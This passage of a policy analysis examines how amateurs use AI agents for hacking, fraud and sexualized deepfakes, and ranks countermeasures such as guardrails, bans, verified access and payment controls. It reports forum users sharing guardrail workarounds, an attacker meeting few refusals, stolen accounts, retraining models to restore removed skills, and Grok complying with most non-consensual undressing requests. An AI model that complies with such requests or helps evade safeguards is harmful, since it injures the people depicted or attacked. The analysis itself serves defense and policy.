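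*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which someone has reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, contains 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. The list counts published reports, and some of the increase probably comes from people looking harder for AI. International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026) reports that breach notices also rose in the first half of 2026, but they don't show whether the attacker used AI.

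Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared public polls from June and September 2026 and detected no such rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents. But three months is a short time, and the polls could easily miss a moderate increase. For example, if each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident in June, a rise to 12% in September would have been within the margin of error. The polls also leave out attacks on companies, which make up many of the known agent cases.

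This expectation would be wrong if ransom payments and fraud losses grew as fast as attempts for two years, with all three measured the same way throughout.

### A few people should still earn most of the money

The top tenth of pharmacy affiliates brought in most of the revenue, and most affiliates of LockBit apparently earned nothing from it. Affiliates with the same tool earned very different amounts because they differed in experience, contacts and access to victims.

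The evidence so far on AI users fits this pattern. Forum members complained that their AI projects made no money, and the OALABS attacker apparently earned nothing either. Hughes and colleagues see encouraging signs that guardrails and saturation limit the growth of new AI-assisted schemes. If thousands of people give similar agents similar instructions, they will compete for many of the same victims.

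But agents may also help with the work that used to separate high earners from everyone else. A beginner with an agent could perhaps set a ransom and write the note fairly well, as the extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 report did with Claude. Leaked or seized records from a service built around agents would be the best test of this. If the top tenth of its users earned less than half of the income, agents would have spread income more evenly than the pharmacy programs did.

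### Bulk abuse should come before careful break-ins

People with cheap tools tend to start with abuse in which individual failures matter little. A spammer can ignore the millions of people who don't reply, and a seller of fake likes can replace lost accounts for a few cents each. But an intruder who makes one obvious mistake inside a company's network may lose access.

The forum research supports this order, since AI affected bots, search spam and romance fraud before it affected hacking. Anthropic's records fit it less well. From the first half to the second half of the year that Guru and colleagues studied, phishing became 8.6% less common and the development of attack tools 12% less common, while some kinds of work inside networks increased. In the public list of AI incidents, AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in none of the cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025 and 79 of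 177 from 2026.

Both sources overrepresent serious cases, because Anthropic looks for dangerous users and journalists don't write about every spam page. Even so, people seem to have started using agents for break-ins within a year or two, sooner than the older record would suggest. The next large increase will probably be in attacks that are both technical and repetitive, such as stealing logins from thousands of small websites. The expectation would be wrong if newcomers mostly used agents for patient attacks on a few large companies while the amount of spam, fraud and fake engagement stayed level.

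### Sellers should cheat would-be offenders

Beginners have long been easy to cheat. Many free phishing kits secretly sent copies of the stolen passwords to someone else, and "Dark AI" sellers offered little that buyers couldn't get from an ordinary chatbot.

A packaged criminal agent would give its seller more chances to cheat the buyer. The agent may need the buyer's passwords, cryptocurrency and access to hacked machines to do its work, and a buyer who can't read code won't know where it sends them.

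This is the least certain expectation, because the same technology also protects buyers. Anyone can ask a mainstream model to look for a hidden address in a phishing kit, and it may well find one. Genuine open-weight models are also free, so beginners have less reason to buy from strangers unless they find the setup too hard. Researchers could test this expectation by having police or a licensed security company buy a sample of such products. The expectation would be wrong if nearly all of them worked as advertised and kept no copies of the user's data.

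### Readers should pay for what senders save

Spam cost the people who had to filter and delete it far more than it earned spammers. Cheap AI text similarly shifts work onto anyone who has to read reports, applications or complaints from strangers.

The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported real security flaws. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that fewer than 5% of the reports from 2025 had been real, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. The maintainers were therefore reading more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Many of the bad reports came from people who had used AI to write something convincing about code they didn't understand. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January.

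Most of these people probably wanted a reward and didn't intend any harm. But the maintainers couldn't tell which reports were worthless without reading them, and ignoring them all would have meant missing real flaws. Better models didn't end the problem. In April 2026 Stenberg said that the project was getting fewer worthless reports, but so many good ones that dealing with them took hours each day.

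Companies that help hacking victims have had a similar problem. International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) describes a Reuters survey that found incidents rising sharply and response teams under growing strain, with some companies reporting unprecedented demand. When response teams are this busy, an amateur's minor attack can delay help for the victim of a much more serious one.

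People who read these reports can use AI too, which may eventually reverse the trend. If maintainers and response teams received more reports each year but spent fewer hours per genuine report, the time spent sorting them would no longer be a good reason to worry about cheap agents.

### Rare disasters should become more likely

The people who attacked Dyn apparently only wanted to disconnect PlayStation players. In the earlier example, 20,000 users of a tool produced a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a year. If agents tripled each user's chance of causing one, the overall chance would rise to 95%.

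Agents may also supply the rare exploits that were missing from the anonymous markets. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It built them from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker could read a victim's files as soon as the victim opened a web page.

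An attacker couldn't reach all of Firefox's roughly 200 million users this way, because they would have to bring people to the page before the update arrived. The experiment shows that a new attack on a major browser now costs less than many laptops, but researchers set it up, so it doesn't show that a beginner could repeat it.

No known attack by an amateur with an agent has caused as much disruption as the attack on Dyn. This is only weak evidence against the expectation, because such severe attacks were rare before agents too. Researchers could count smaller events of the same type, such as attacks on one supplier that interrupt a hundred or more other organizations. If these had not become more common two years after anyone could download models as capable as Mythos Preview, the expectation would look doubtful.

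### Could the history mislead us?

The best reason to distrust these comparisons is that the earlier tools didn't supply expertise. Booters sold one kind of attack and botnets sold the delivery of messages, while an agent can do much of an expert's work. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyber operations haven't had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. If the shortage is what prevented severe attacks, we can't use decades of experience with the earlier tools to predict what will happen when expertise becomes cheap.

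The payment bottleneck may not last either. An agent that can plan a break-in may also learn to negotiate with victims, find buyers for data and move money, which would raise the success rate toward the figures in the last column of the table. Defenders would also have less time to respond. A kit becomes less effective as filters start to catch it, but an agent's user gets a better model every few months without doing anything.

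Old defenses still work against faster versions of old attacks. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research, released around a security conference in August 2026, that found AI increased the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods. Defenders have agents too. Before open-weight models caught up, organizations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. But those weaknesses still have to be repaired, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can itself help attackers.

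Lack of expertise was only one reason most abusers stayed poor. Banks stopped transfers, victims refused to pay, and competitors used up the same mailing lists. Even a very capable agent can't make a bank release a frozen payment, although it may find a bank that checks less carefully.

The reply is fairly strong for abuse that has to make money, where the history is probably a good guide. It is much weaker for people who only want to expose, embarrass or disrupt, such as the French-speaking activist, because they don't need a bank's cooperation. Relying on the history could lead us to seriously underestimate what one such person can do.

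### How official forecasts changed

In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a forecast called *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The centre expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more intense, but it thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still have to be involved.

The attack that Google's researchers described in November 2026 nearly contradicts this forecast, since hardly anyone took part. Whether it does depends on what counts as "advanced", because stealing logins from many websites can be a simple crime on a large scale. The forecast was right that attacks would become faster and more common, but it probably underestimated how soon agents would be able to work alone.

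By June 2026 official warnings had become more urgent. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a call to action in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. The newsletter interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people.

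The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, were more hopeful about the long run. According to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), they expect AI to increase the risks in the near term but eventually to strengthen security if governments and companies invest and coordinate. That condition makes the forecast hard to test, because if security gets worse, its supporters can say that governments and companies did too little. The British forecast of 2025 named a kind of attack and a date, which makes it easier to test and more useful for learning how accurate such forecasts are.

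## Which measures would limit abuse of AI agents?

An AI agent on a provider's servers stops working when the provider closes the account behind it. This makes the provider a control point, meaning a service that many offenders depend on and that can be used to stop them. PayPal was a control point for booters, but it saw only their payments. An AI provider sees what the user asks for and what the agent does. Websites, hosting companies and lawmakers can also act, but mostly with less information.

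### Guardrails and persistence

When Google removed booters from its search results, they became harder for beginners to find but remained available. Guardrails have much the same effect. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now block some requests as they arrive, such as those for developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. The company is also building ways to detect an agent that carries out many steps of an attack by itself, because each step may look ordinary.

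The best evidence that guardrails slow people down comes from the forums. Hughes and colleagues found that members shared ways around them fairly easily at first, but from late 2024 they complained that such methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own machines, which were slower, less capable and demanding to run. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough difficulty to keep beginners from building large schemes but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

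The break-ins with hosted agents support the second half of that conclusion. The attacker whose logs OALABS studied met only ten refusals in more than 1,000 sessions. This shows that a persistent person of modest skill could accomplish a lot with the models of early 2026. Guardrails may still have stopped other people, because anyone who gave up after the first refusal left no break-in to study.

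Hacking is hard to guard against because a request to examine a company's network reads the same whether it comes from a thief or from a tester the company has hired. When few users are abusers, even an accurate filter can also flag more honest users than attackers. Suppose a million people use a programming agent and 500 of them attack others with it. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 450 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. A stricter filter would catch more attackers but also interrupt more people who repair software.

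### Grok as a test of friction

A request to undress someone in a photograph is much easier to recognize. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude image. Hughes and colleagues see such sales as a sign that guardrails were working, since few people would pay for something that any chatbot made for free. They suggest tracking the price over time to measure how well guardrails work. Cheaper computing would also lower the price, so researchers would need to compare it with the price of a similar lawful service.

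At the end of 2025, this kind of abuse became free and easy on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Users could ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok published the result. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, a 14-fold increase.

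Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Conger and her co-authors used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) each used a random sample.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
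|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Dec. 31 – Jan. 8 | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29 – Jan. 8 | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Dec. 25 – Jan. 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | – |

The shares differ partly because they rest on different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated, from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, that about 23,000 of the images showed children. Chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The center didn't examine users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the people shown had agreed to the changes. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts addressing Grok were replies to other people's posts, and that simple requests were enough to get such changes.

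Specialized websites had offered sexualized AI images for years before Grok did, but to far fewer people. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, compared with 79 from five other leading sites. The other sites' images were probably more explicit, so the difference in harm may be smaller than the difference in volume. Even so, casual users seem to have far outnumbered the people willing to seek out a specialized tool.

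Publicity contributed to the surge, as did the lower effort required. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Some of the new users may have joined in because so many people were talking about it, and would have lost interest anyway.

X then restricted the feature in two steps. On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), it limited image generation to paying users. About a week later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues write that the first step significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure.

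In AI Forensics' data, verified users, who mostly pay for that status, made 22% of the images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody subscribed just to continue, the total fell by 78%. By January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had also dropped from about half to less than 10%. As a rough estimate, these changes together would have cut the number of such images on X by about 96%.

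Refuge, a British charity that helps victims of domestic abuse, objected that the paid-only rule might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability" but allowed X to profit from the abuse. The reduction on X was probably more than marginal, but Refuge was right that the abuse hadn't stopped.

Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told it that the people pictured hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a fall that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, so it was possible to build a chatbot that refused them.

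An investigation in June found that such images were still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that several people are suing over naked images they allege the chatbot made from photographs of them as children. There is no count of the images people made in private, so we don't know how much of the abuse stopped and how much continued in private.

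Some abusers don't need Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a community on the message board 4chan that makes such images for free and targets people who aren't famous, among others. Open-weight image and video models, which no provider's guardrails cover, have made this easier.

The Grok case therefore suggests that small obstacles can prevent much casual abuse. They probably matter less for break-ins, where the request is harder to judge and the user has to put in more effort anyway.

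### Bans, and accounts that belong to someone else

An offender whose account is closed can open another, just as a booter can get a new web address after its old one is seized. Bans cost offenders more when they come sooner. If a replacement account costs $20, access costs about 67 cents a day when the provider takes 30 days to notice the abuse, and $20 a day when it takes one. When bans come that quickly, the offender also has to start each job again.

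Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and in help with avoiding bans. In 2026 they also saw more sellers who took money for cheap access to Claude and delivered nothing. As with stolen cards, these scams make the trade less useful to beginners without any action by the provider.

Stolen accounts are a more serious problem. The OALABS attacker and the French-speaking activist both used Claude access that belonged to other people, so a check on new customers wouldn't have stopped either of them. A provider can require a new login when an agent starts running on an unfamiliar machine, notify the account's owner, and make login keys expire quickly. These measures would interrupt honest developers' work, especially if they leave agents running overnight on rented servers. There are no public figures on how many stolen accounts such checks have caught.

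Bans also require providers to examine what customers do, which reduces customers' privacy. Hughes and colleagues point out that the police could use chatbots to watch offenders, and forum members know this. Fear of being watched may discourage some casual users, but it can also deter a journalist or a victim from asking a sensitive question.

### Access for people who can show who they are

Booters called themselves "stressers" and claimed to sell network testing, but they let customers attack any address. AI companies can add a check that booters lacked by verifying users before allowing riskier requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using its models for riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make. OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

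Verifying professionals lets a provider set stricter guardrails for everyone else. In the earlier example, if 800 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged users were already verified professionals, only 200 honest people would still face a ban. But that benefit goes to people with an employer and the right documents. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher in a country the program doesn't serve well may have neither.

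A provider that checks who a user is also learns little about the system that user will target. The two engineering students in the espionage group that Anthropic described might well have looked like suitable applicants. Providers could reduce this risk by asking users to prove that they control the system they want to test, for instance by placing a code on its website. That would inconvenience honest testers, and thieves would still have a reason to steal verified accounts. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejects or how often verified users abuse their access.

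### Leaving the skill out of an open-weight model

Like Mirai's code, an open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released, so any protection has to be built in beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

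So the filtering took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. If the scores were chances of success in repeated, independent attempts, a user would need an average of 1.23 attempts per success instead of 1.10, a difference that someone with a motive would hardly notice.

Filtering probably does so little because breaking into a computer draws on the same knowledge as building or repairing one. A model that has learned to program and manage networks can work out much of the rest. Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is narrower, but this result gives little reason to rely on it to prevent hacking.

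People can also retrain a model to restore knowledge that its maker removed. Hughes and colleagues cite research on communities that share child abuse material, whose members retrain models to produce what the makers tried to prevent. One skilled person can do this and publish the result for amateurs to download. Removing knowledge also hurts honest users, because a defender who wants to test a network gets the same weakened model, and its maker can't make an exception for one person's copy.

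### Telling agents and people apart

Websites receive an agent's traffic no matter whose model it runs on. Many Telegram bots already operate openly as bots, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for agents, using identifiers. An identifier would show a website that it was dealing with an agent, and could include details such as who is responsible for it. The site could then slow the agent down, refuse certain actions or report a problem to the right company.

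An abuser can leave off an agent's identifier. Identifiers would help only if many legitimate agents carried them and websites treated unidentified automated traffic with more suspicion. Forum members already advertise services that remove the watermarks AI companies add to images, so some people would probably sell services that remove identifiers too. Identifiers would also harm people who rely on agents, including some with disabilities, if websites used them to block all agents.

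Limits on new accounts apply whether or not a platform can recognize an agent. Suppose an account costs ten cents to verify, lasts five weeks and may send ten messages a day. It can send 350 messages in that time, at a cost of about $286 per million. Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in $7.86 per million messages, so it would have made a large loss under such a limit. A romance fraudster who expects thousands of dollars from one victim could still easily afford the account. The limit would also restrict new users with an urgent reason to write to many people, such as someone organizing help after a flood.

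Since January 2026, forum members have talked more about using farms of real phones and rented home internet connections to get past platforms' device checks. This suggests that the checks make abuse more expensive. The checks also favor people who can afford the equipment.

Proof of personhood would go further. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital certificate that an issuer gives to each person only once. The holder can use it to show a website that they are a real person who hasn't already registered there, without revealing their name. The cryptography is meant to keep websites from linking their records of the same person, and to keep the issuer from seeing where the certificate is used.

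Stricter identity checks could make fake accounts more expensive. Verifying one costs almost 50 times as much in Japan, where buyers of SIM cards have to show photo ID, as in the United Kingdom. But fake accounts are still for sale in Japan, and people could also sell or lend their certificates, or let an agent act in their name. How well certificates protect privacy depends heavily on the issuer, which has to check who people are before giving them a certificate that hides their identity. People without documents could lose access to ordinary websites, and a government that issued the only accepted certificate could silence someone by refusing to renew theirs.

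### Payment and hosting companies

After PayPal closed the accounts of the booter vDOS, most of its PayPal customers didn't switch to bitcoin. Payment companies could also close the accounts of sellers of criminal agents and fake nude images. Banks could delay large transfers to new recipients to give fraud victims time to notice. Honest customers would wait longer for some payments, and lawful businesses that resemble the banned ones might lose their accounts.

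In the four-stage model, collecting payment was the main obstacle for agent users, so keeping it difficult should limit abuse more than further improving guardrails would. This works against anyone who needs the money, however skilled. But it is less effective against criminals who already take cryptocurrency, and it does nothing to stop people who want to expose or humiliate someone.

Hosting companies matter most for open-weight models. The best of these models need far more powerful hardware than most people own, so an amateur will usually have to rent it. A company that runs the model for its customers can add guardrails and close accounts, which the model's maker can no longer do. A company that only rents out machines sees less of what its customers do, and would have to inspect their private work to see more. Abusers can look for a less careful company, as spammers and booter operators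 did, or use a hacked server. Hosting companies will also gradually lose control as hardware gets cheaper.

### A warning after the first refusal

The British adverts reached people while they were searching for a booter, but later campaigns elsewhere had mixed results. An AI provider could time such a message more precisely by showing it when a model refuses to help with an attack. The message could say that the attack is a crime and mention a legal place to practice.

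Warning users after their first refusal would cost almost nothing, though some honest users would find it insulting. A provider could easily test the warning by showing it to a random half of these users and comparing how many in each half try again with different wording. If 40% normally try again and the warning lowers this to 35%, about 1,500 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Retrying isn't the same as attacking, but it is closer to attacking than clicking on an advert is.

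A warning is unlikely to deter someone who already knows the attack is illegal, and it could alert careful offenders that the company has noticed them.

### Targets that are harder to enter

Fixing known weaknesses, requiring a second proof of identity and limiting what each login can access might have prevented or contained the breaches at TalkTalk, Change Healthcare and PowerSchool. These measures would work against an agent as well as against a person.

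This protects the target whether the attacker uses Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Limiting what each login can access also reduces the damage when other defenses fail. If the PowerSchool account had given access to the records of 50 schools instead of thousands, the same theft would have exposed only those 50 schools' records.

These measures require organizations to pay staff and put up with updates that sometimes break other software, and they require users to log in twice. Small organizations often can't afford them. Attackers can also use AI to turn a published fix into an attack before others install it, so monthly updates may no longer be fast enough. Experts in workshops held by Kelley and colleagues expected AI to help attackers outpace existing defenses at first, but later to make the defenses much better.

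### Legal duties in late 2026

Breaking into a computer was a crime long before AI agents existed, and ordering a booter attack was illegal even when many operators thought it was legal. The newer laws mostly concern companies, and the most specific ones cover fake sexual images.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned in September that companies had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an EU ban on AI tools that make nude images of people took effect in the first week of December.

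Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The Grok case gives some support to both. Before the images appeared, the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its services, including the spread of illegal content. But AI Forensics pointed out in January that this law didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't directly govern each image a model produces. A company could therefore restrict a feature on its social network but leave it available on a separate website or app. A recent ban on the tools themselves could close that gap, but nobody has had time to measure its effect.

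Removal duties are limited by how platforms detect abuse images. Platforms find known images by comparing digital fingerprints with those in a database, and Kelley and colleagues write that, historically, the same few hundred thousand images of child abuse circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image has no match in the database, so either someone has to report it or another program has to classify it, and that program will sometimes remove lawful pictures.

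There is also evidence of displacement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that the trade survived on three other websites after the TAKE IT DOWN Act neared approval and MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for such videos, closed. The two events came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate, and the Act's removal duty hadn't yet begun. The people on those sites were also committed enough to look for a new one. Grok's casual users may respond differently to a law that makes the company remove the button.

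### Which measures come first

For break-ins and fraud, the measures that work against both casual and committed offenders deserve the first place. This ranking is a judgment based on the older record and the limited evidence on agents:

| Rank | Measure | Effect on casual users | Effect on committed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better-secured targets | Stops many | Stops some and limits the damage |
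| 2 | Action by payment and hosting companies | Stops many who need money or rented machines | Lowers income and raises costs |
| 3 | Guardrails with verified access | Stops many | Slows them |
| 4 | Fast bans and protection of accounts from theft | Stops many | Slows them |
| 5 | Limits on new accounts, proof of personhood | Stops much bulk abuse | Raises costs |
| 6 | Warnings | May stop some | Little or none |
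| 7 | Agent identifiers | Little until most honest agents have them | Little or none |
| 8 | Filtering of training data | Little for hacking | Little for hacking |

Legal duties are not ranked separately because they work by making companies adopt the other measures. They matter most where a company profits from the abuse or saves money by ignoring it.

The order of priority depends on the kind of abuse. For fake sexual images, guardrails come first, along with legal duties for companies that won't add them. People can't secure photographs that are already online the way a company secures a server, and cutting off payments won't stop someone who only wants to humiliate a classmate. Spam and fake engagement need thousands of accounts and earn very little from each, so limits on new accounts matter more for them than for break-ins.
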